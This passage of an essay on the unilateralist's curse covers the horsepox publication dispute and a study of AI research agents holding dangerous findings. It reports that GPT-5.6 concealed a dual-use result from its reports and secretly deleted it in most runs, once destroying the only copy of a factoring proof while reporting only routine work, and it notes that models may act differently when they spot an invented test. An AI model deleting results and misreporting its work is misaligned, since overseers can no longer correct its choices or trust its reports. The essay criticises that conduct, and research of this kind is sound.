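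The paper's history shows how the curse can affect journals too. If each journal has a 30% chance of accepting a hazardous paper, authors who try five have an 83% chance of publishing it. Journals reject papers for many reasons, so the two refusals do not prove that those editors saw a danger. Still, Inglesby is right that one willing journal is enough, and that a veto at the publication stage is a poor safeguard. He wants scientists, public health experts and ethicists without a stake in the work to review such experiments before anyone funds them. He also wants journals to publish their reasoning so that others can learn from it. *PLOS One* did not publish its committee's deliberations, although several people had written urging it not to print the paper.

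On balance, the critics of publishing the full method have the better case, because the benefits did not require publishing it. Whether the experiment itself was an example of the curse is less clear, because nobody polled the other scientists who could have done it. The dispute seems to have had little lasting effect. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, and Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, observed that nobody seemed to notice. Vaccinia is already widely used as a vaccine, and the horsepox paper had already shown how to synthesise a related virus, so there was less new to object to.

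### AI agents with dangerous findings

AI systems that do research may also have to decide what to report. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, tested four models in this position. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent, had verified a major finding, and could send its organisation only one message, a progress report. They also said that no human could make the discovery in a lifetime and that reports often leaked to the military. The major finding came from mathematics, biology or physics and appeared alongside a few routine ones. It was often dual-use, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. The instructions did not mention danger, so the model had to recognise any danger itself.

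OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the runs it also deleted the result without telling anyone. In one run, an agent destroyed the only copy of the factoring proof and then reported only ordinary findings. OpenAI's newer Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted anything, and always reported it when they did.

The scenario gave the models unusually good reasons for secrecy. If no human could rediscover the finding, withholding it would keep it secret, and if a report would probably leak to the military, the models could not safely tell only the people who needed to know. A model that withholds a finding under these conditions might well report it under normal ones. Models may also behave differently when they can tell that a situation is invented.

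Even if withholding a finding is right, secretly deleting it is still a bad response. Deletion rules out publishing later, and the organisation can't correct a mistake it never hears about. If the unreleased models behind the 2026 encryption warning had secretly deleted their results, officials could not have told anyone to replace the old systems. An agent that openly says it has withheld something dangerous leaves the decision with people who can seek advice, though the statement may attract attention if it leaks.

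A model's caution also wouldn't reliably keep a discovery secret. Suppose ten copies of a company's model make the same discovery, and each has a 93% chance of leaving it out of its report. If the copies decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Copies of one model probably make similar choices, which would lower that figure, but other companies' models may choose differently.
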